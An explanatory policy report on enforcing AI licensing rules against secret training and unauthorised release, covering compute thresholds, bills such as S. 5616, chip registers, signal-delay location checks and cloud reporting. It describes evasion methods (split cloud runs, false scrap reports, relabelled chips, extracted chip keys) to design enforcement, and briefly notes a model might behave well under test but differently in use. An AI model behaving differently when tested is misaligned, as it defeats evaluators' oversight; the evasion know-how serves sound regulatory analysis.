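# Enforcing AI Approval Rules Against Secret Training and Unauthorised Release

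## What an approval regime forbids and how a firm can break it

An approval regime for artificial intelligence (AI) requires a firm to get a government's permission before it trains or releases a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Many writers call this licensing. Governments already run such regimes for air travel, power generation, banking and new medicines, and proposals for an AI equivalent go back at least to 2016. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a body like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go on sale. A few months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing advanced models in a legislative framework. By December 2026, Congress had several such bills before it and had passed none.

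An approval rule depends on the government noticing when a firm ignores it, which is hard with AI. Training takes place inside private data centres, on chips that also do ordinary work. The trained model is a file that fits on a few disks, and a firm can use it for months without showing it to anyone outside.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking some further step, then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take it. Testing without a veto does not meet this definition, nor does a barrier to entry without testing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, was a reporting rule because it made developers report certain test results but did not require a licence based on them.

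The combination also gives firms a reason to comply. Drug companies earn more from their newest products than from old ones, so even a profitable company depends on the regulator's goodwill for its next approval. An AI developer that wants to sell its next model openly would be in much the same position. Enforcement is harder against a developer that never intends to seek approval, because it lacks this incentive.

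### Permission to train and permission to release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for licensing frontier models. Its co-authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as from universities and think tanks. The paper separated two points at which a government could require a licence. At the release gate, a developer needs a licence to deploy a model, meaning to make it available to users outside the firm, and must meet safety standards to keep it. At the training gate, the developer needs permission before it starts the training run, the computation that produces a model by adjusting its parameters on data.

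Requiring approval before release is the more familiar approach, since drug regulation works that way. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that it would be enough for models capable of large-scale harm. Thieves or insiders can take a model before its release. Developers also use models internally and try them on small groups of outside testers, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may never go on general sale, because the developer uses them to produce intellectual property and sells that instead. Anderljung and colleagues cited two precedents: experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate to fly, and the US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, whose holders must register and submit to inspections.

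They thought licences were justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other rules appear inadequate. They also warned that premature regulation could lock in bad standards, burden safety research and strengthen the largest firms.

A regime could also require a third approval, for the hardware, before training begins. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) gave the example of Microsoft needing a licence for a data centre, and OpenAI needing one licence to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. Smith also described a cheaper arrangement, in which the government issues only a release licence but makes it conditional on how the firm trained the model. This would let the release licence cover training too, but only for firms that eventually apply for one.

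### How the law measures a training run

A licensing law has to say which models it covers. Most drafts use the amount of arithmetic that goes into training, in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). Engineers estimate it with a short formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. The six is a count of operations. To process one token, the chips perform roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

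C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N in the formula counts only the active ones. The later stages of training, in which a model is trained on answers it generates, need a separate count.

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", and imposes extra duties. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Llama 3.1 falls between the two thresholds.

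Legislators set the threshold in computation because approval has to come before training, when a developer already knows roughly how much computation it is about to buy. They would rather regulate dangerous capability itself, but nobody can measure the capability of a model that does not exist yet. A high threshold also spares small firms, because runs that large are expensive. Large runs occupy many chips for a long time. An Nvidia H100, the usual chip for comparison, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for about 29 days, or 10,000 of them for more than nine months.

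The measure is still a proxy for performance. Anderljung and colleagues proposed it only as an initial way to identify the most advanced models, and noted that better data and algorithms can produce the same performance with less computation.

### Six ways to break the rules

Under a regime with both gates, a firm can commit six kinds of violation.

- Undeclared training: the firm trains a covered model and tells the regulator nothing.
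- Understated training: the firm declares a run but reports less computation than it used, for instance by leaving out the later stages or by presenting one long run as two short ones.
- Unapproved internal use: staff put a finished model to work, writing code or doing research, before the regulator has cleared it.
- Release without approval: the firm sells access to the model, or publishes its parameters as open weights, which nobody can afterwards recall.
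- Release of a model other than the approved one: the regulator examines one version and customers receive another, which the firm has since trained further or connected to new tools.
- Continuing after a stop order: the regulator orders a halt, and the firm resumes the run at another site or keeps using a copy.

These violations differ greatly in how much an outsider can see. The regulator can get the same access to a public release as its users have. Only employees and whoever operates the computers can see internal use. Understated training is difficult in a different way, because the regulator already knows about the run but has to dispute a number that the firm itself calculated. To detect a swapped model, the regulator has to compare two versions that may behave alike on most questions.

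The list also depends on which stages require approval. If the law requires approval only for release, a firm can train a model in secret and use it internally indefinitely without breaking the approval rule, although it may breach a duty to report.

### S. 5616 as a worked example

Few proposals describe a complete approval regime. One that did was the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), a U.S. Senate bill. Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced it on 19 December 2024 with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, under a new Under Secretary, and authorised $50 million for it.

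Under the bill, a covered model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train and that users in the United States can access. It must also be either broadly capable and general-purpose, or designed for outputs on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. To "deploy" a model means to release it (including open release), sell it or otherwise provide access to it outside the developer's custody, so a developer's own use of its model is not deployment. A covered data centre is a set of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s in the number format common in training.

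The Office would have designed an evaluation to test whether a model adds to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk, compared with what a person could do without such a model. A developer that wanted to deploy would have run this evaluation, submitted the findings and given written notice. The Under Secretary could then have opened a review, which had to end within 90 days of accepting the notice. If the review found that the developer had not sufficiently reduced those risks, the Under Secretary could have prohibited deployment, with an explanation. The developer could have asked for a second review, also within 90 days, and could have appealed to the Secretary of Commerce.

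Around this gate the bill placed duties on other parties:

| Who | Duty under S. 5616 |
|---|---|
| Developers | Follow federal standards for adversarial testing and cybersecurity, and report on doing so |
| Owners of covered data centres | Report each site's location and owner |
| Chip sellers and cloud providers | When dealing with foreign persons, record the customer's name, internet address, place of use and beneficial owner, and report transactions that could threaten national security |

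Its enforcement clause allowed the Under Secretary to fine anyone up to $1 million per day for failing to comply with the Act, and the Attorney General to ask a federal court for an order. It also made knowingly deploying a prohibited model punishable by up to ten years in prison.

The bill leaves gaps that violators could exploit. It does not require approval before training. The customer checks apply only to foreign buyers, so an American firm renting American chips would not trigger them. The threshold for registering data centres is high enough that a site with 20,000 H100s would not have to register, though it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five months. No clause bars a firm from releasing a model during the 90 days, although the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. The prison sentence applies only to models that the Under Secretary has already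 prohibited, so a firm that skips the notice, and therefore never receives a prohibition, risks the daily fine and a court order but not prison.

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It lapsed there when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, fifteen days after the bill's introduction.

### The law at the end of 2026

No American or European law in force in December 2026 requires a firm to get permission before training a frontier model, or to get the kind of licence Carpenter and Ezell define before releasing one. The duties in force are mostly to notify, test and publish.

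In the European Union, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can release the model without waiting for the Commission's response. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish information about a new model and report critical safety incidents, and the larger ones must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both state laws apply a revenue test only to "large" developers. China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Public-facing generative AI services there must complete a filing before launch, but this requirement does not depend on how much computation was used in training.

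The US federal government has relied on agreement with AI companies. Six of them signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight alongside a September 2026 executive order. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. Even so, current practice may be closer to an approval regime than the statutes are. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A company that departed from that approach would still not break any licensing statute.

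That bill is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in December 2026. Two other bills accompany it, and both would let the government block a dangerous model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or how much it puts into development. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating training, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

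The word "licence" in the FRONTIER Act can mislead, because it applies to auditors rather than models. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the version that members of the House introduced in July. That version covers models above 10^26 operations and requires the very largest developers to hire licensed outside auditors.

S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would tie deployment to a federal evaluation programme. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would in practice require AI companies to get a permit for work on advanced AI. Wilkins (2026) calls it the Ban Superintelligence Act in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

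### Why drug-style approval fits AI poorly

Most advocates have the FDA in mind as a model, and Carpenter and Ezell examined why it works. A drug regulator deals with a molecule, which stays the same after approval. The firms are known and not too numerous, and the risks are familiar enough to measure. Clinical trials involve hospitals, funders and outside statisticians, so a firm can hardly run one in secret. Carpenter and Ezell found problems with applying nearly all of this to frontier AI, but said they had not shown approval to be impossible.

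It is hard to define when a developer or customer has changed an AI model enough that it needs a new approval. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can fine-tune it, and anyone can embed it in software that lets it do more. Evidence about one version may be of little use in judging the next, whereas thousands of patients taking the same pill provide a usable sample. A law can reduce this problem by listing the changes that require another review. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, certain later modifications or operating a large data centre, but each added requirement gives the regulator more to monitor.

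They think measurement is perhaps the most important obstacle. Doctors know what liver damage from a drug looks like and how to estimate its probability. The worst harms from AI have no established indicators, and some may be harms nobody has imagined. Testers who try to provoke dangerous behaviour can look only for what they have thought of. Financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis had the same weakness, and did not cover a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well under test and differently in use. S. 5616 dealt with the measurement problem by narrowing the review to a handful of weapons-related and cyber risks, each compared with a baseline. That makes a decision possible but leaves out other dangers, such as loss of control over a model.

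The FDA's own history is evidence against this whole line of criticism. Its founding law of 1906 gave the federal government power to inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not to block them before sale. Review before marketing came in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could learn in the same way from registration and reporting rules for AI. They concede that if the most severe risks materialise while the regulator is still learning, there may be no way back. Half a century of gradual improvement is also too slow for an industry in which 18 months counts as a long delay.

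Their remaining doubts concern enforcement directly. Even the FDA struggles to make firms keep their promises. Companies committed to 85 follow-up studies when the agency approved their drugs in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26. Banking supervision has more than 60,000 examiners and uses hundreds of indicators per bank each quarter, and nothing comparable exists for AI developers. Drug regulators also get help from insurers, who will not list an unapproved medicine, and from doctors, few of whom will prescribe one. A firm can use an unapproved model internally without the cooperation of any such outside group.

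Foreign developers are another difficulty, because a firm or a state can build its models where the rules are weaker. Carpenter and Ezell note that competition between jurisdictions does not always lower standards. For example, Europe began with laxer drug approval than the United States and moved towards the American standard.

Their reply on secret development is more concrete. A laboratory may not announce a new model, but frontier training uses so much computing power, electricity and money that it is difficult to hide from the suppliers. If regulators or third parties can measure that consumption, they may be able to detect the model. The companies that sell or rent out the chips are best placed to see it.

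## Tracking AI chips and the customers who rent them

AI chips, which are processors specialised for AI work, are easier to track than anything else that goes into a frontier training run. Data can be copied almost for free, and electricity and engineers have many other uses, but AI chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them for Nvidia and most of its rivals outside China. TSMC buys its most advanced lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

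A large run also needs many expensive chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many chips smugglers have taken to China, lists batches of H100s that cost about $25,000 per chip. At that price, the 100,000 H100s for a month-long run of 10^26 FLOP cost $2.5 billion, and the 10,000 for the slower run still cost $250 million. The newest hardware is also heavy. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes.

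In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend concentrating on chips rather than on the search for secret data centres. They would monitor both, but expect chips to be the more reliable target because the supply chain is narrow, whereas a developer can spread one training run over several modest, unremarkable buildings (distributed training).

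### A chip register from factory to scrap

A chip register would work much like government records of cars or firearms. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests pairing a central chip register with location checks. A complete register would record each chip's progress through five steps.

1. Manufacture: the factory gives every working chip a serial number and a secret digital key, and sends the numbers to the regulator.
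2. First sale: the chip designer reports which company bought the chip, usually a server manufacturer.
3. Transfer: each later seller reports the new owner, and the chip stays on the seller's account until the buyer confirms receipt.
4. Use: the owner declares the building that houses the chip and reports at fixed intervals which chips are still there.
5. Disposal: the owner proves that it has destroyed a dead chip, and the regulator closes the entry.

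The regulator can then check each owner with simple arithmetic:

chips on site = chips bought − chips resold − chips scrapped

Comparing the chips a company has imported with those found at its sites can reveal a discrepancy, as it did for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 were mostly recent models, and Epoch AI estimates that they equal about 111,000 H100s in computing power. In a single cluster, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under a month. The gap does not prove smuggling, because chips can also be in storage or in transit. Epoch AI models the number that reached China as anywhere from none to all of the missing chips.

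The records are most likely to be wrong when a chip changes hands. Chip designers often do not sell to the final user, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller first. Any of them can lie about the next buyer. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, found Chinese universities buying restricted chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials. A register that relies on invoices would miss any chip they do not itemise.

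Periodic counts can also fail. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites a report by The Information that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers already sent to China and stuck them on other machines. Inspectors are harder to fool if they read the chip's secret key electronically instead of reading labels, but this takes longer and requires the owner to switch the machine on.

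A firm could also hide working chips by reporting them as broken. Some chips do break, so a firm with 100,000 could falsely report 5 per cent as dead and keep using those 5,000 off the register. To prevent this, the regulator would need to see the broken chips. It would also have to register the millions of chips already in use when the register began, and for those it would depend on what owners declared.

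### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A register says where a chip should be. To check this without sending an inspector, a regulator can time how long the chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

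maximum distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2).

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is usually much closer, since cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign its answer. With several servers, the regulator can draw a circle around each one, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

The method resists cheating because an owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply to a server in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds over ordinary fibre. A reply in 3 milliseconds would place the chip within 300 km of the server and rule out China. Signals travel faster over radio links and hollow fibre, at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would assume that speed and conclude from a 10-millisecond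 reply that the chip is within 1,500 km.

IAPS judges that locating a chip by signal delay is much less precise than satellite positioning but much harder to falsify. It considers the method precise enough for export controls, which usually depend on which country a chip is in. An approval regime often needs to know which building a chip is in, and signal delay is too imprecise for that. A circle with a 1,000 km radius around Chicago includes both Atlanta and Toronto. Even a one-millisecond reply only places a chip within a 100 km radius, so the check could miss a move from a declared data centre to an undeclared one in the next county.

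The weak point is the secret key. If someone extracts it, an ordinary computer near the server can respond in place of a chip on another continent. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue and think current chips probably need better protection against tampering. An owner can also leave the chip disconnected. Lawful owners take machines offline for repair too, so the regulator has to decide how long a chip can go without responding before that counts as suspicious.

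In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who, with two colleagues, had compared ways to track chips. They considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network structure or signal delay. Only physical inspection and geolocation by signal delay met their requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

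They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. Feldgoise still called signal delay's limitations serious and saw inspections as a useful follow-up when a reply looks wrong.

### Permits that run out

Unlike location checks, offline licensing would stop or slow a chip unless its owner regularly obtained a new permit. The owner gets a fresh random number from the chip and sends it to the regulator. The regulator issues a digitally signed permit that names the chip, repeats the number and grants a set amount of computation. The chip checks the signature, counts down its remaining computation as it works, and stops or slows when the allowance reaches zero. The random number changes each time, so an old permit cannot be reused. The chip needs no live connection, so the owner could deliver the permit on a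 memory stick.

An H100 at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier performs about 10^21 FLOP in 30 days. A regulator could issue monthly permits of that size, so that a stolen or smuggled chip would stop working within about a month. But 100,000 chips with such permits could together perform 10^26 FLOP, and the regulator could not tell from the count whether they had trained one covered model or answered customers' questions. Offline licensing limits who can use chips and how much, but it enforces a training approval only if the regulator grants allowances too small for an unapproved run, which would also restrict lawful work.

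*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that would put the permit check into small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand copies across a chip would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of these blocks, although no single protective casing would cover them all.

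Nobody has built on-chip metering to the standard a regulator would need. Ansari says it still needs research and development, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it, then another four years before enough chips have it. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters for its arithmetic operations, but they were designed for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat, because software that controls the chip can access them.

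### What chips carry now and what US law requires

Location checks are much closer to use. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers of the delay method have demonstrated it on H100s. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the company had deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang, 2026). When Nvidia first presented its monitoring software for chip fleets in December 2025, installation was optional for customers. That suits an honest owner who wants to prove compliance, but a smuggler would not install it.

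The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

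US law requires export licences for advanced chips bound for China and certain other countries, but in early December 2026 it did not require chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act would change this for exported chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether someone has diverted an exported chip, and could be signal-delay software or periodic on-site audits.

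On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which would require businesses to track their chips. The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on it that week.

Even if these measures pass, the Chip Security Act would apply only to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. It would not cover an American firm that buys American chips and trains a model in Texas. An approval regime would therefore need its own domestic register, and probably its own statute.

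### What a cloud provider can see

A developer can rent chips instead of owning them. A know-your-customer rule would require cloud providers to verify who their customers are and report certain purchases, as banks do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a rule like this even to enforce its existing chip rules.

Providers already hold much of the information. For billing, they record how many chips of which type a customer used and for how long. According to Ansari, they also know how those chips are connected, how much power they draw and how much data crosses the network. An identity check would add the customer's legal name, its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control it), its key staff and the stated purpose of the work. The payment shows who is funding the account, which may not be the company on the contract. None of this requires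 the provider to read the customer's code or data.

Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40 per cent efficiency, which costs roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. If that were the threshold, a warning at a tenth of it would come at about 7 million H100-hours. The provider would then report the customer's identity and owners, the number and type of chips, the dates and the stated purpose. The regulator would check whether the customer had approval.

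American rules on identifying customers who rent AI chips have been partial and short-lived. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, sought identity checks only on foreign customers of US cloud companies, and S. 5616 had the same limit. Epoch AI notes that current export controls generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips located outside China, subject to end-use limits and sanctions lists. Companies that cannot buy a restricted chip can therefore often rent one legally.

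The rule also covers only firms that rent chips. The largest developers increasingly run their own data centres, whose use does not appear in billing records. Google both develops frontier models and sells cloud computing, so a rule requiring it to report large customers would partly require it to report itself. The regulator needs such firms to declare their computing use directly, and it needs a way to audit those declarations.

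### Customers who split their work

A customer can stay below every provider's warning level by splitting a training run across several providers. If each provider issues a warning at 7 million chip-hours, a run of 69 million can be split among eleven accounts of about 6.3 million each without triggering a warning. The customer can open each account through a different shell company so that the names don't match. Training a single model across separate companies is harder, because their chips exchange data more slowly than chips in one cluster. Other parts of the work are easy to divide, such as producing practice answers for the later stages of training, which many separate clusters can do by running copies of the same model.

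Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. An American bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Treasury. Some customers try to avoid the report by making several deposits of $9,000, which is called structuring. To counter this, the law requires banks to add up the deposits that one person makes on the same day. Banks must also file separate reports on suspicious activity, which can involve amounts below the limit. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is itself a crime, even if the money was honestly earned.

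All three would transfer to cloud computing with some changes. A training run lasts months, so the total would have to cover something like a year instead of a day. It would also have to cover all providers. Competitors do not share customer lists, so each would report even moderate use to the regulator, which would add up the reports. If the law made deliberate splitting an offence, prosecutors would not need to prove what the customer had trained. They would have to prove intent, though, and many companies use several clouds for good reasons, such as price or protection against outages.

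The volume of reports would be manageable. About 800 H100s running constantly provide seven million chip-hours a year. Epoch AI's figures imply that there were about 22 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, so fewer than 28,000 customers could reach that level even if owners rented out every chip. By comparison, American banks file around 20 million cash reports a year, most of them about lawful business.

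Foreign providers and false identities are harder to deal with. A cloud company outside the regulator's jurisdiction has no duty to report, and adding up usage across accounts works only if the regulator can tell that the accounts belong to the same person. Kondi had to trace a web of beneficial owners for just one company, Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025.

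### How much gets past the current controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggling since then is the best available evidence of how well governments track chips when a buyer wants to hide them. Three estimates of its scale exist, and Epoch AI has converted them to a common unit:

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents smuggled | 90 per cent range |
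|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's central estimate is that diverted chips provide about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate comes from two calculations. One starts with known cases of diversion, then adjusts down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each one sells.

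The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the figure from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. All three also depend on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of it, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Halving that share would double the part of the estimate that depends on it. Sellers' claims offer a rough check. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s.

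The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about nine-tenths of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. A register that only checked the biggest buyers' purchases against their holdings might have caught most of that volume. It would have done little about small dealers, who may be numerous and are much harder to count.

The prosecutions show what gives smugglers away. In February 2025, Singapore police charged three men over servers worth $390 million after an anonymous tip. In August, US prosecutors charged two people behind a Californian company, ALX Solutions. Its export papers named recipients in Singapore and Malaysia, but its payments came from Hong Kong and China. A Florida case that November involved 400 older Nvidia chips and Janford Realtor, a front company that sold no property. In December, prosecutors in Texas announced that the owner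 of Hao Global had pleaded guilty. The plea agreement accounts for 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Workers in that scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

The 2026 cases are larger. In March prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and others over $2.5 billion of servers. According to the indictment, the servers went to a company that could not store or use that many, and brokers sent most of them on to China. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to that buyer long before the charges became public. On 1 October police arrested the owner of another Californian company over more than $300 million of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

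Another indictment, on 8 December, concerned Megaspeed. Prosecutors accuse a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring with other businessmen on Megaspeed's behalf (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) connected the charges to the earlier Super Micro allegations. Bloomberg's reporters had already compared Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's inventory.

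Most of these clues came from people or paperwork. They included a tip, a payment from the wrong country and a buyer with no room for its purchases. Feldgoise lists similar sources for the Commerce Department, including trade data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks on foreign buyers. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities had also hidden location devices in shipments they considered risky. In May 2026 the Senate voted to create a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling.

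Detection has been slow. The Super Micro indictment describes $510 million of servers that reached China in April and May 2025, and the charges followed about ten months later. A developer with enough chips can finish a frontier training run in one month. Prosecution this slow may deter future smugglers, but it would not stop an illegal run in progress.

Chip sellers have not filled the gap. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. But at the Senate hearing in December 2026 he said he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, and he argued in his written testimony that no company could stop the smuggling alone.

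These results may be too pessimistic as a guide to domestic enforcement. A smuggler works abroad, through companies that can disappear after one sale. A major AI developer buys in its own name and has premises, staff and bank accounts that a court can reach, so its chips should be far easier to register. It also has less reason to hide them, because it can buy 100,000 chips lawfully and keep only the training run secret.

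### Objections on security, privacy and cost

Nvidia's public position on built-in controls is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Any mechanism that lets an outsider reach a chip might also let in an attacker, and foreign customers may suspect that Washington can switch off the chips they bought. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip designed for the Chinese market. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill of the same name does not require anything that hinders a chip's operation, such as kill switches or geofencing.

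That answer is fair for location checks, which only require the chip to sign a number, but not for offline licensing, which is a kill switch by design. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited permits, and a regulator that withheld permits by mistake could halt a hospital's computers along with a developer's. Regulators could reduce these risks by dividing the signing key among several institutions and issuing new permits well before the old ones expire, but early renewal would also give a violator more time before its chips stopped working.

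Privacy is a stronger objection to cloud reporting than to location checks. A delay measurement reveals only a chip's general area. A competitor can use chip-hours to infer when a company is about to release a new model, and a national register would give spies and saboteurs a list of the most valuable data centres. Egan and Heim's design keeps code and customer data out of the reports, and the regulator could ask for detail only above a warning level. A central database would still be worth stealing, so the regulator would have to protect it as closely as banks protect account records.

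In CSET's simulations, checking location by signal delay costs less than physical inspection, but someone still has to follow up the alerts. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Commerce Department's export control bureau as extremely short of resources. Supporters say location checks would let the bureau concentrate on suspicious chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that reliable checks would let the government approve more exports, which could offset some of chip companies' costs.

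Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* doubts that knowing a chip's location is useful. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's local customers, or it might belong to a training cluster that an intermediary controls for someone in China. Feldgoise would treat an unexpected location only as a lead for investigators. That is a reasonable reply for export controls, since a chip in a forbidden country is already evidence of an offence. Location tracking is much less help with a domestic developer that trains an unapproved model in its declared data centre, because every chip there would report the correct location.

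## Finding undeclared data centres from outside

Chips missing from the register still need a building, a large supply of electricity and some way to get rid of heat. A regulator can look for all of these without the developer's cooperation.

### The footprint of a training run

The power a run needs depends on how quickly the developer wants to finish. Suppose it wants to complete 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At 40 per cent efficiency an H100 performs 0.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so

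number of chips = 10^26 ÷ (7.8 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 32,000.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that to 1.4 kW per chip, which gives

power = 32,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 45 MW.

A run of 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold, would need 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) uses a similar ratio of power to chips, about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s.

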